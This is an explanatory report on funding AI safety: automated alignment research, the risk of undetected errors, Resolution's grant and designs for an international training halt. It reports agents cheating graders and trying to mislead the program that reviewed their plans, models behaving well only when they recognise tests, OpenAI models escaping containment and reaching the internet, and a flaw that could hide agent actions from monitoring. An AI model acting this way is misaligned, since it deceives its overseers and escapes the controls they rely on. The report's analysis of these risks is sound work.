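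CERN's division of labour would work with any of these arrangements. The seven countries behind the European Future AI Initiative are considering providing 100 million hours of graphics-chip time a year, enough to keep about 11,400 chips running constantly. A tenth of that would give each of the roughly 1,100 people in AI safety a chip all year. At the rental price of $2.50 an hour assumed earlier, that share would be worth $25 million a year, much less than a new laboratory would cost. Researchers could use the chips immediately to study models that anyone can download, but they would still need the companies' permission, or a law, to study the most capable ones.

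## Can computing power and AI researchers replace scarce people?

Even if everyone in AI safety had a chip, they would still have to think of experiments worth running. An automated alignment researcher, an AI system that carries out alignment research with little human help, would also come up with the experiments. Donors could then fund research by buying computing power, without waiting for new researchers to be trained.

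How much this would ease the shortage of people depends on how much of the work they must still do. If people must do a fifth of the work in every project, and AI systems do the rest instantly and for free, the same people can finish at most five times as many projects. The field's roughly 600 technical researchers could then do the work of at most 3,000. If people must do half the work, output can at most double, however much computing power the donor buys.

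### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and the company's head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning systems much more capable than people. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, check that it was trustworthy, and then run it on a lot of compute. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

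That December, the team published an experiment on how people might supervise a system more capable than themselves. A model roughly as capable as GPT-2 labelled the examples GPT-4 learned from. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed much better than its supervisor and close to the level of GPT-3.5, though worse than it would have with correct labels.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had come second to products. Fortune then reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Fortune's sources, people familiar with the team, were anonymous, but Leike's public complaint supports them.

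OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members across its other research groups to help the whole company meet its safety goals. Sam Altman agreed with Leike that there was a lot more to do, and he and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI would continue its safety research. The promise of computing power had also been vague, because it gave a total for four years but no amount for the first year. Even so, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* listed several safety teams at OpenAI but no named successor to Superalignment.

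A safety team inside an AI company has to compete with the company's products for chips. A donor who wants alignment researchers to have compute should therefore buy it for them or sign a contract that states how many chips they will get and when.

### The $100 million guess

In November 2025, GradientDissenter wrote that AI systems could not yet automate safety research, so it made no sense to spend money running them for that purpose. If they became able to, a donor could spend almost any amount this way.

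GradientDissenter also guessed, very roughly, that human safety researchers could use about $100 million of compute a year in their experiments. Researchers outside AI companies did not feel short of compute, while those inside found large amounts very useful. Perhaps the outside researchers had not imagined what they could do with more. Besides more compute, they would need engineers and software to run large experiments.

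At the rental price of $2.50 an hour assumed earlier, $100 million would keep about 4,600 chips running all year, which is seven or eight for each technical researcher in the field. A researcher can plan and interpret only so many experiments, which limits how much compute each one can use. AI agents that design their own experiments would raise that limit.

### When a test can score the work

Nine months later, AI agents could do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small, freely available models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, which sells Claude.

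For each fault, four agents surveyed earlier research, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the outcome. The agents could read one another's results and code before trying again. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

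The agents tried to improve the model on three to five public tests of the fault. On each test, their score was the share of the possible improvement they achieved:

(new result − old result) ÷ (perfect result − old result)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would therefore score 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so an agent could not succeed by ignoring a difficult test. With an ordinary average, a method that scored 0.8, 0.8 and 0 would still get 0.53. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

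For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up in audits where another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for correcting seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for that long would cost about $130. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for one idea.

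This comparison favours the agents. They tried about 150 methods for each fault and kept the best, while the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not improve them. The $130 also excludes the cost of the chips and of the human work to choose and check the tests.

That human work mattered a lot, because when agents optimised for a single test, their gains did not carry over to other tests. Human advice about which method to try seemed to matter much less, since 30 runs that began with a researcher's idea did no better than 30 that began without one.

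In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that version's score on the same kind of audit.

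GradientDissenter's view is therefore out of date for known faults that have good tests. If each agent also has its own chip at $2.50 an hour, $100 million would run about 1,750 agents around the clock for a year.

### When people have to judge the work

Much alignment research has no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They gave each question to an agent that also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for running the model and further credit for chips. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' work.

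One question, from researchers at AISI, was about the personas a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The reviewers rejected both agents' papers, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their early ideas resembled those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer built into the system rejected every draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again.

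A bigger budget would probably not have helped, because both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used up its budget in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents also had to produce a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing. Some of the people who ran the study were already known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They disclosed this and released the reviews so that others could check their interpretation.

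| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Correct ten known faults in small models | Answer the central questions of two unpublished papers |
| Feedback during the work | A score after each training run | AI reviews of drafts |
| Final judge | Unseen tests and AI audits | Researchers who had studied the same questions |
| Result | Improvement on all ten faults | Two rejections |

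The main experiments in both studies used the same model, so the difference probably comes mostly from the tasks, although the software around the model also differed. Newer models may do better. In November 2026, Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* listed Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra among the latest releases.

However, a donor may not be able to buy access to the best AI researchers. Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Money spent running such models also goes to the companies that alignment researchers are supposed to scrutinise.

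### Errors that reviewers miss

A human expert could see that the two rejected papers were bad. Convincing but wrong research from agents would be a more serious problem, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, written while they were at AISI. They considered a plan in which each generation of AI agents gathers evidence that the next generation is safe. They argued that people could end up confident in a dangerous system even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work.

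Some research tasks, such as writing code for an experiment, have clear standards of success. Others depend on judgement, and on some of these people consistently err in the same direction. One crucial task of this kind is judging how a model will behave elsewhere from its good behaviour in tests. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's co-authors, gave an example in an interview with Reed (2026). At DeepMind he worked on Sparrow, a model that was fairly good at avoiding racist answers to factual questions. After his team trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

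Combining evidence is also difficult. Suppose each of five tests has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 cases. But if there is a 5% chance that the model recognises all five as tests and behaves well, they will all miss it in at least 5% of cases. A reviewer who overlooks this shared weakness will be far too confident, even if every test result is correct.

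AI agents may make such shared weaknesses more common, because copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach, as did 95% of those for reducing power-seeking. The similarity did no harm where an unseen test could check the results. If the agents had been judging whether a new model was safe, a thousand copies might have been little more reliable than one.

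Bowkis and colleagues also expected AI agents' errors to be harder to notice than human errors. Training rewards work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested.

Agents also sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. They noted that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about agents that do.

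Human researchers make mistakes too, and in most sciences later experiments correct them. Bowkis and colleagues argued that alignment researchers cannot rely on this, because a company might release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. Mistakes in capabilities research are easier to correct, since a developer soon notices if a new model is weak and can try again. The same AI agents may therefore speed up capabilities research more than alignment research.

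Checking even a small share of the methods by hand would take many people. At the pace of the Anthropic study, 1,750 agents would test nearly ten million methods a year. Spending an hour on each of the most promising 1% would take about 50 full-time reviewers. The reviewers would also need a way to choose that 1%, and automatic scores can do this only where people trust the tests.

### What a proof can settle

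One reply to this objection is to give agents work that a computer can check. Lean is a programming language for mathematics, and a small program can confirm that each step of a proof written in it follows from the steps before, so readers don't have to trust whoever found the proof. This works even for proofs of millions of lines, which no one could reliably check by hand. Zvi reported in *AI #196* in November 2026 that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859, and that Anthropic had since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000.

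A person still has to read the theorem and its assumptions to judge whether they describe anything that matters for real AI systems. This takes much less reading than checking the proof, which is far longer, but it requires the kind of judgement that the agents in the Kirgis study lacked. A theorem about an idealised learner may be true but have little bearing on a large neural network. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme faced the same problem.

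Researchers can catch some of these errors with experiments. If a theory predicts that a training method will make models honest, they can test the prediction by training a small model. Success would not show that the method will work on a far more capable system, but a clear failure can show that the theory is wrong or incomplete. Agents may be most reliable at finding flaws in proposed methods, because a person can check one counterexample much more easily than a general claim of safety. Irving argued that such negative results are also valuable, since they could rule out an unsafe way of training or justify slowing down.

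### Resolution's $160 million

Irving is now testing this approach on a large scale. In June 2026, he and others from AISI and Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, launched a research organisation called Sequent. They later renamed it Resolution because a start-up was already using the name. Jacob Pfau, another co-author of the paper on undetected errors, also joined the founding team.

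In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, more than four times the $36 million that Redwood Research received. Of the $160 million, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring success and compute needs. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026).

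*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* had recommended smaller trials before any grant of this size. Coefficient instead committed $108 million at the start, and the announced conditions on the rest do not mention research results. The large initial commitment saved time, which matters if Irving is right that superintelligence could arrive within two or three years, but Coefficient will learn whether the approach works only after paying for much of it.

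Resolution plans to combine theory with small and medium-sized experiments. One subject it will study is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a weaker judge find the truth. Theorists can try to prove that honest arguments win when both sides argue as well as possible. But the proof is useless if training never produces systems that argue that way, so Resolution also wants to understand how networks learn. AI systems will propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and check proofs, while experienced researchers choose the questions and definitions.

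The organisation's launch post cites the paper on undetected errors and says the founders are not confident that automation will succeed in time, even with AI systems that aren't scheming. They hope that requiring an idea to pass both mathematical and experimental checks will filter out more false progress than either kind of check alone.

Resolution has grown quickly. It first planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. By August its staff was "approaching 30", and it had merged with Timaeus and found an office, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. A job advertisement on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board mentioned more than 60 staff within six months. These are signs that Resolution can hire and organise itself, but they do not yet show that AI systems have made its researchers more productive. It would be early to expect that about six months after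 its launch.

Much of the grant may still go to people. If the firm $108 million lasts three years, Resolution can spend $36 million a year. Sixty staff at an assumed $400,000 each, including overheads, would cost $24 million, leaving $12 million to run about 210 agents all year, each with its own chip. If all of the conditional $52 million also went to compute, it could run about 510. On these assumptions, Resolution would still spend less than Todd's $100 million a year. It hopes to raise at least ten times its initial funding if it can show that many automated projects succeed in parallel.

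Resolution aims to reduce the need for researchers, but for now it is competing for them. It acknowledged that it may worsen the shortage of experienced people who could found other organisations. It does not plan to hire beginners who need a lot of mentoring, so other organisations will have to train the people who might later check its agents' work. Some of its first staff came from the AISI team that ran the UK Alignment Project, which now has to manage its 60 grants without them.

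## What would a global halt to large training runs require?

Resolution aims to speed up alignment research, while a halt would give it more time. If Irving is right that superintelligence could arrive within two or three years, even a five-year fellowship is too slow. Money can pay for many people to work at once, but it can't speed up steps that must be done in order, such as long experiments that each depend on the result of the last.

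A halt also depends more on legal authority than on money. Only governments could give inspectors the right to enter a data centre in Texas or Guizhou, and nearly every government would have to take part. Researchers at MIRI estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

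These estimates come from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its governing council, and other states would join over time. A second design, Plan A, appeared in July 2026 in *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo.

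### Setting the limit

MIRI's draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and could do smaller runs freely. People could keep using existing models.

The table puts these numbers in practical terms. It assumes that a chip like Nvidia's H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, the price used earlier.

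| Size of run | Rental cost | Time on 16 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | $17,000 | 18 days | 7 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.7 million | 5 years | 29 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | $174 million | 500 years | 8 years |

The limit is low compared with the compute used to train recent models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the largest recent models probably took more than 10^26. Because a run at the limit costs less than $2 million, the ban would affect universities and small companies as well as Google. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

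Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a limit based on ability. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would let regulators block a model that passes a certain level of ability without matching improvements in safety, though he has not proposed specific thresholds. Such a limit targets the danger directly and would allow harmless large models. But developers often learn what a model can do only by training it, whereas they can calculate the size of a run before it starts. Scher and colleagues want to stop training earlier, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another.

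### Finding the chips

Inspectors can't enforce a limit on training unless they know where the chips are. Under MIRI's draft, intelligence and police agencies would look for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site.

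Under the table's assumptions, a cluster of 16 chips would need five years to reach the banned size but could pass the lower threshold in under three weeks. Five such clusters working together over the internet could reach the banned size in a year if the connection didn't slow them down. In practice it would, but the rule would still have to cover small clusters that cooperate.

Scher and colleagues argue that registering new chips and waiting for the old ones to become obsolete would not be enough, because the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not on their share of the total. A country that hid 1,000 chips could finish a banned run in a month, even if inspectors watched ten million others. Scher and colleagues also reject a voluntary register, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

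### Inspecting without taking secrets

Inspectors then have to work out what the chips are doing, ideally without learning anything a competitor could use. Training a large model normally requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a chip that answers customers' questions works alone or in a small group. Inspectors could therefore often tell the two apart with a device that measures the traffic between chips without reading it. This is becoming harder because models trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, spend much of their training producing answers.

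Inspectors could also check random samples of an operator's computation. The operator would keep a sealed record of all its computation, and a machine that both sides trust would rerun the sampled pieces and report only whether the results matched. If the operator has falsified a fraction *f* of the record and inspectors check *n* pieces, the chance that they miss the fraud is (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 5% of the record false and 60 checks, that is about 4.6%. Inspectors could therefore catch most cheating without seeing most of the work, but only on chips they know about.

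No such system is ready for use between rival powers. Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors permanent physical access to the chips, then replace some inspections with tamper-resistant devices built into the chips. They concede that inspection could leak sensitive information. Companies might accept that risk if every rival faced it, but a government that trains military models on the same chips would find it harder to accept.

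### Penalties

Suppose a company expects to make $10 billion from a banned model and would lose the model if caught. If the chance of detection is 90%, a fine of just over $1.1 billion removes the expected profit. At 50% the fine must exceed $10 billion, and at 20% it must exceed $40 billion, which most companies could not pay. Good inspection therefore matters more than heavy fines. Prison sentences for executives might deter a company that could not pay, but not a state that ordered the run itself.

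If a state pursued a forbidden project, the coalition in MIRI's draft would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and its members could then use other means to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues compare this with past interventions against countries that broke arms control agreements. Some governments have used sabotage and air strikes against suspected nuclear programmes, so in the worst case a halt could lead to armed conflict. Countries without nuclear weapons would face that threat more than those with them.

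### Deciding when it ends

MIRI's draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the ban once alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving the problems they set themselves, experts agree on methods that would work for superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse. A single, globally monitored project might then cautiously build more capable systems. They expect this could take decades.

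Researchers may struggle to build that record during a halt, because nobody could train more capable systems to test their methods on. They could still do a great deal with existing models. In the study by Chen and colleagues, in which AI agents corrected known faults, each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip. Each run used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation at the lower threshold, if the rule counts only new computation and not the computation used to train the original model. Success would justify confidence in the methods for today's systems, and political leaders would have to judge how far it applies to stronger ones.

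Scher and colleagues doubt that automated research would shorten the wait much. An AI system able to solve alignment quickly might already be dangerous, and a weaker one might not solve it. They think automation might work with far more caution than AI companies now show, but that nobody should rely on it.

### How Plan A differs

In Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments jointly control frontier development. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* called the plan an arms control deal that would let both countries take the time they need without worrying that the other was cutting corners. Kokotajlo's group recommends the plan but doesn't predict that it will happen.

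| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | No superintelligence until the conditions are met, perhaps for decades | Superintelligence in 2040, after ten more years of preparation |
| Computing power | A fixed limit on the size of training runs | Continued growth under joint control |
| Research on better algorithms | Legal ban on work that leads towards superintelligence | Deliberately slowed, with ideas made public |

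Plan A and MIRI's draft treat research in nearly opposite ways. Under Plan A, progress comes mostly from more computing power, which inspectors can count, while the two governments hold back new algorithms, which are harder to see. It also requires developers to publish their ideas so that the public and outside experts can judge the risks. MIRI's draft would stop the most dangerous research altogether.

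A critic of Plan A argued on LessWrong that openness could be fatal, because someone might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on ordinary hardware. The critic wanted penalties for sharing advances, and Chinese and American researchers permanently stationed in each other's laboratories. One of Plan A's authors replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks, but was open to them if they had enough political support. Another commenter pointed out that if both governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. Inspectors in every laboratory would not prevent this, and the critic conceded that such a discovery would be very bad news even if it stayed secret.

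A critic proposed reversing Plan A's priorities by limiting the supply of chips and letting research continue more slowly, and thought this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Kokotajlo's group also sketched a longer halt called Plan S, and told the critic that it might be better than Plan A. A reader who preferred Plan S wanted to use the extra decades to make people more intelligent, as in the fifth entry on Kross's list. A member of Kokotajlo's group replied that raising everyone's intelligence that much was very unlikely even within 60 years, and that enhanced people might build superintelligence faster.

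MIRI's design is better if alignment could take generations, while Plan A is better if ten years of careful work would be enough or if no treaty could last much longer than that. If the treaty collapsed after a decade, either design would leave each side with chips and a strong reason to use them before the other did.

### What a halt would cost

Inspection would be the cheap part of a halt. Stationing 10,000 inspectors, 20 at each of 500 data centres, would cost the coalition $2.5 billion a year, assuming $250,000 per inspector including overheads. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency spends less than €200 million a year from its regular budget on checking that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Intelligence agencies would also have to spend money looking for hidden chips, but even a total of $10 billion would be small compared with the industry being policed.

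Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. Besides training, this pays for ordinary cloud computing, chips that run existing models for customers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. If a third were for training, which is only an assumption, a halt would put about $240 billion of spending a year in doubt, nearly a hundred times the cost of the inspectors and about 1,100 times what the AI safety field spends.

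That figure could overstate the loss, because companies could spend the money on something else and use many of the chips to run older models. It could also understate the loss, since companies invest only when they expect to earn back more than they spend. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would hurt industry and financial markets and give up the American lead. A donor who campaigned for a halt would bear almost none of these losses, which would fall on shareholders, workers and people who would have benefited from better models. This is another reason the decision belongs to governments.

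### The pauses of 2026

Two companies stopped some of their own training in 2026. One of them, OpenAI, did so in August after an unreleased model escaped from the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September, another research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems, repaired the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October. This second pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

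OpenAI's pause in frontier training shows that a large developer can stop at short notice. But OpenAI decided for itself when its repairs were good enough. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Under a treaty, inspectors would have to confirm such repairs before training resumed.

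On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that smaller research runs were continuing, that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work, and that more than 100 others would follow. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art before using that model for research into more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

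Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew the original date or will see the new run begin. Anthropic's October prospectus had also mentioned a delay of more than a month, and because false statements to investors carry legal penalties, even the article accepted that something had been postponed. But Anthropic kept releasing models, including two on 9 November, so the delay provides little evidence about whether a company would accept a halt that reduced its sales.

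Both companies now want rules that apply to their rivals. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that OpenAI said its September pause had hurt its competitive position and called for common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind. Altman and Brockman also proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, with new safeguards required at each step. This supports the view that voluntary pauses will stay short while competitors keep training.

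### What insiders asked for

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The letter is good evidence that many people in the industry want governments to be able to slow this development. It doesn't show that they want a halt now, since they asked only for the option, and one signatory warned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse.

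Amodei went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry control the pace of development together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic has committed to the first step and begun working with such evaluators. These evaluators could become a model for treaty inspectors, but a company can withdraw voluntary access at any time.

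In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes careful developers can make the risks very small. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei gives no argument for this belief about careful developers, and that even the best practice Anthropic aims for is far from good enough. Much of the disagreement about a halt is over whether careful development can make AI safe. A delay of some months may be enough if careful work on the next few models would make them safe, but more time for research is worth much more if nobody yet knows what careful work would consist of.

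### Washington and Beijing

MIRI's draft depends on an agreement between the United States and China, and the two governments began to talk about AI in 2026. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

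President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) said they had agreed on basic rules for AI safety, but the claim rests on that one report, which mentioned no limit on training. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described a narrower agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. A warning channel and shared tests would help a future treaty by letting officials learn about each other's systems, but they do not require either country to count its chips or let the other's inspectors in.

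On the day of the meeting, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation or "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi's call was not an offer to stop training either, and the country that is behind can more easily favour restraint. The United States had tightened its controls on advanced chips just before the meeting. A joint register would require China to reveal every advanced chip it owns, including any it obtained despite those controls.

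Trump's position rules out a binding halt for now, though that position may change. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But she is only one House Democrat, and Congress could not bind China. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

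### Could someone get round it?

Scher and colleagues rely on inspection to catch states that hide projects, and on sanctions or disruption against states that break the agreement openly. Open violation may be the harder case, because a country that withdrew would already have data centres full of chips. If the coalition destroyed existing chips and the factories that make them, the country might need ten years or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this to keep the benefits of today's models, and admit they may not have struck the best balance.

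Better algorithms could make the limit ineffective even if everyone obeyed it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in just over four years a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today. Some advances come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is thought to have cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

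This is why MIRI's draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, few enough for governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers. But a ban on sharing ideas is much harder to check than a ban on using a thousand chips for a month. One LessWrong commenter thought that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, in which case a limit on training would slow research by itself. Governments could then try the limit first and restrict research only if models trained within the limit kept improving quickly, though they might notice too late if the commenter is wrong.

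### Who would hold the power?

Readers of Astral Codex Ten who discussed Plan A worried that the officials who set the limit from day to day could keep AI scarce to enrich its owners, or use the search for hidden data centres as an excuse to raid people they dislike. One reader imagined American immigration officers, with a larger budget and Chinese partners, hunting for chips. Another replied that immigration officers can't do their job without detaining people, whereas officers closing a data centre can send everyone home.

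Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their plan, but think that racing ahead is more dangerous, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is close. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology whose effects spread slowly, a halt would give governments new surveillance powers with very little benefit. One reader who saw AI this way offered to support an agreement if AI pushed yearly economic growth above 10%, pushed unemployment above 20%, or created a proven security threat much worse than any so far. Such triggers would avoid an unnecessary halt, but the first two could come after dangerous models already existed.

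### What would people lose?

Another reader pointed out that if governments had slowed AI ten years ago, biologists would not have AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins. MIRI's draft would exempt narrow systems like it. AlphaFold 2 took an estimated 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train, below even the lower threshold. But its designers borrowed ideas from general research on neural networks, and a research ban might have prevented some of that work.

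General systems might also help to cure diseases sooner. Suppose a ten-year halt delayed medical advances that would have saved ten million lives a year. The delay would then lead to 100 million deaths, or 1.25% of a world population of eight billion. Counting only people alive today, the halt would be justified if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. Scher and colleagues believe the risk is at least 10%, which would easily justify the halt, but someone who puts it at 1% could not justify a halt that long even if it removed the risk entirely.

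The calculation also depends on how people use the time. Delay alone only postpones the danger. If alignment researchers made no progress during a ten-year halt, the halt would give people alive today ten more years but do nothing for those who came after them. Better security or safeguards against the concentration of power could also reduce the risk in that time, but funding alignment research well would be one of the best ways to make a halt worthwhile.

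### What a donor could fund now

Private money could help make a halt technically possible. Negotiators would need to know how small a hidden training run inspectors can detect, and how much of a company's work inspectors would have to see. Remote checks on what a chip is doing are still at an early stage, and Scher and colleagues think chip owners could probably defeat them if inspectors did not know where the chips were.

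A donor could pay for a test site where one team tries to hide a banned training run among ordinary work and another tries to find it. Renting 1,000 chips for a year would cost $22 million at $2.50 per chip-hour, and 50 engineers at $400,000 each would cost $20 million. The total would be less than half of Todd's $100 million a year. The teams could repeat the test about once a month with a run of 10^24 FLOP, or far more often with smaller runs, and most early experiments could use a tenth of the chips. If the inspectors kept missing the hidden run, governments would learn this before relying on inspection in a treaty.

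Smaller grants could pay lawyers to draft inspection rules that protect trade secrets, or researchers to estimate how many chips are missing from existing records. If both governments agreed, a company could volunteer a data centre where a joint American and Chinese team could practise inspections. Scher and colleagues propose starting with steps that build trust between countries and adding restrictions later, so parts of this work would be useful even if no halt followed. The same methods could check compliance with a 60-day waiting period or confirm that a company had delayed a training run.

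## How fast can a large budget be spent well?

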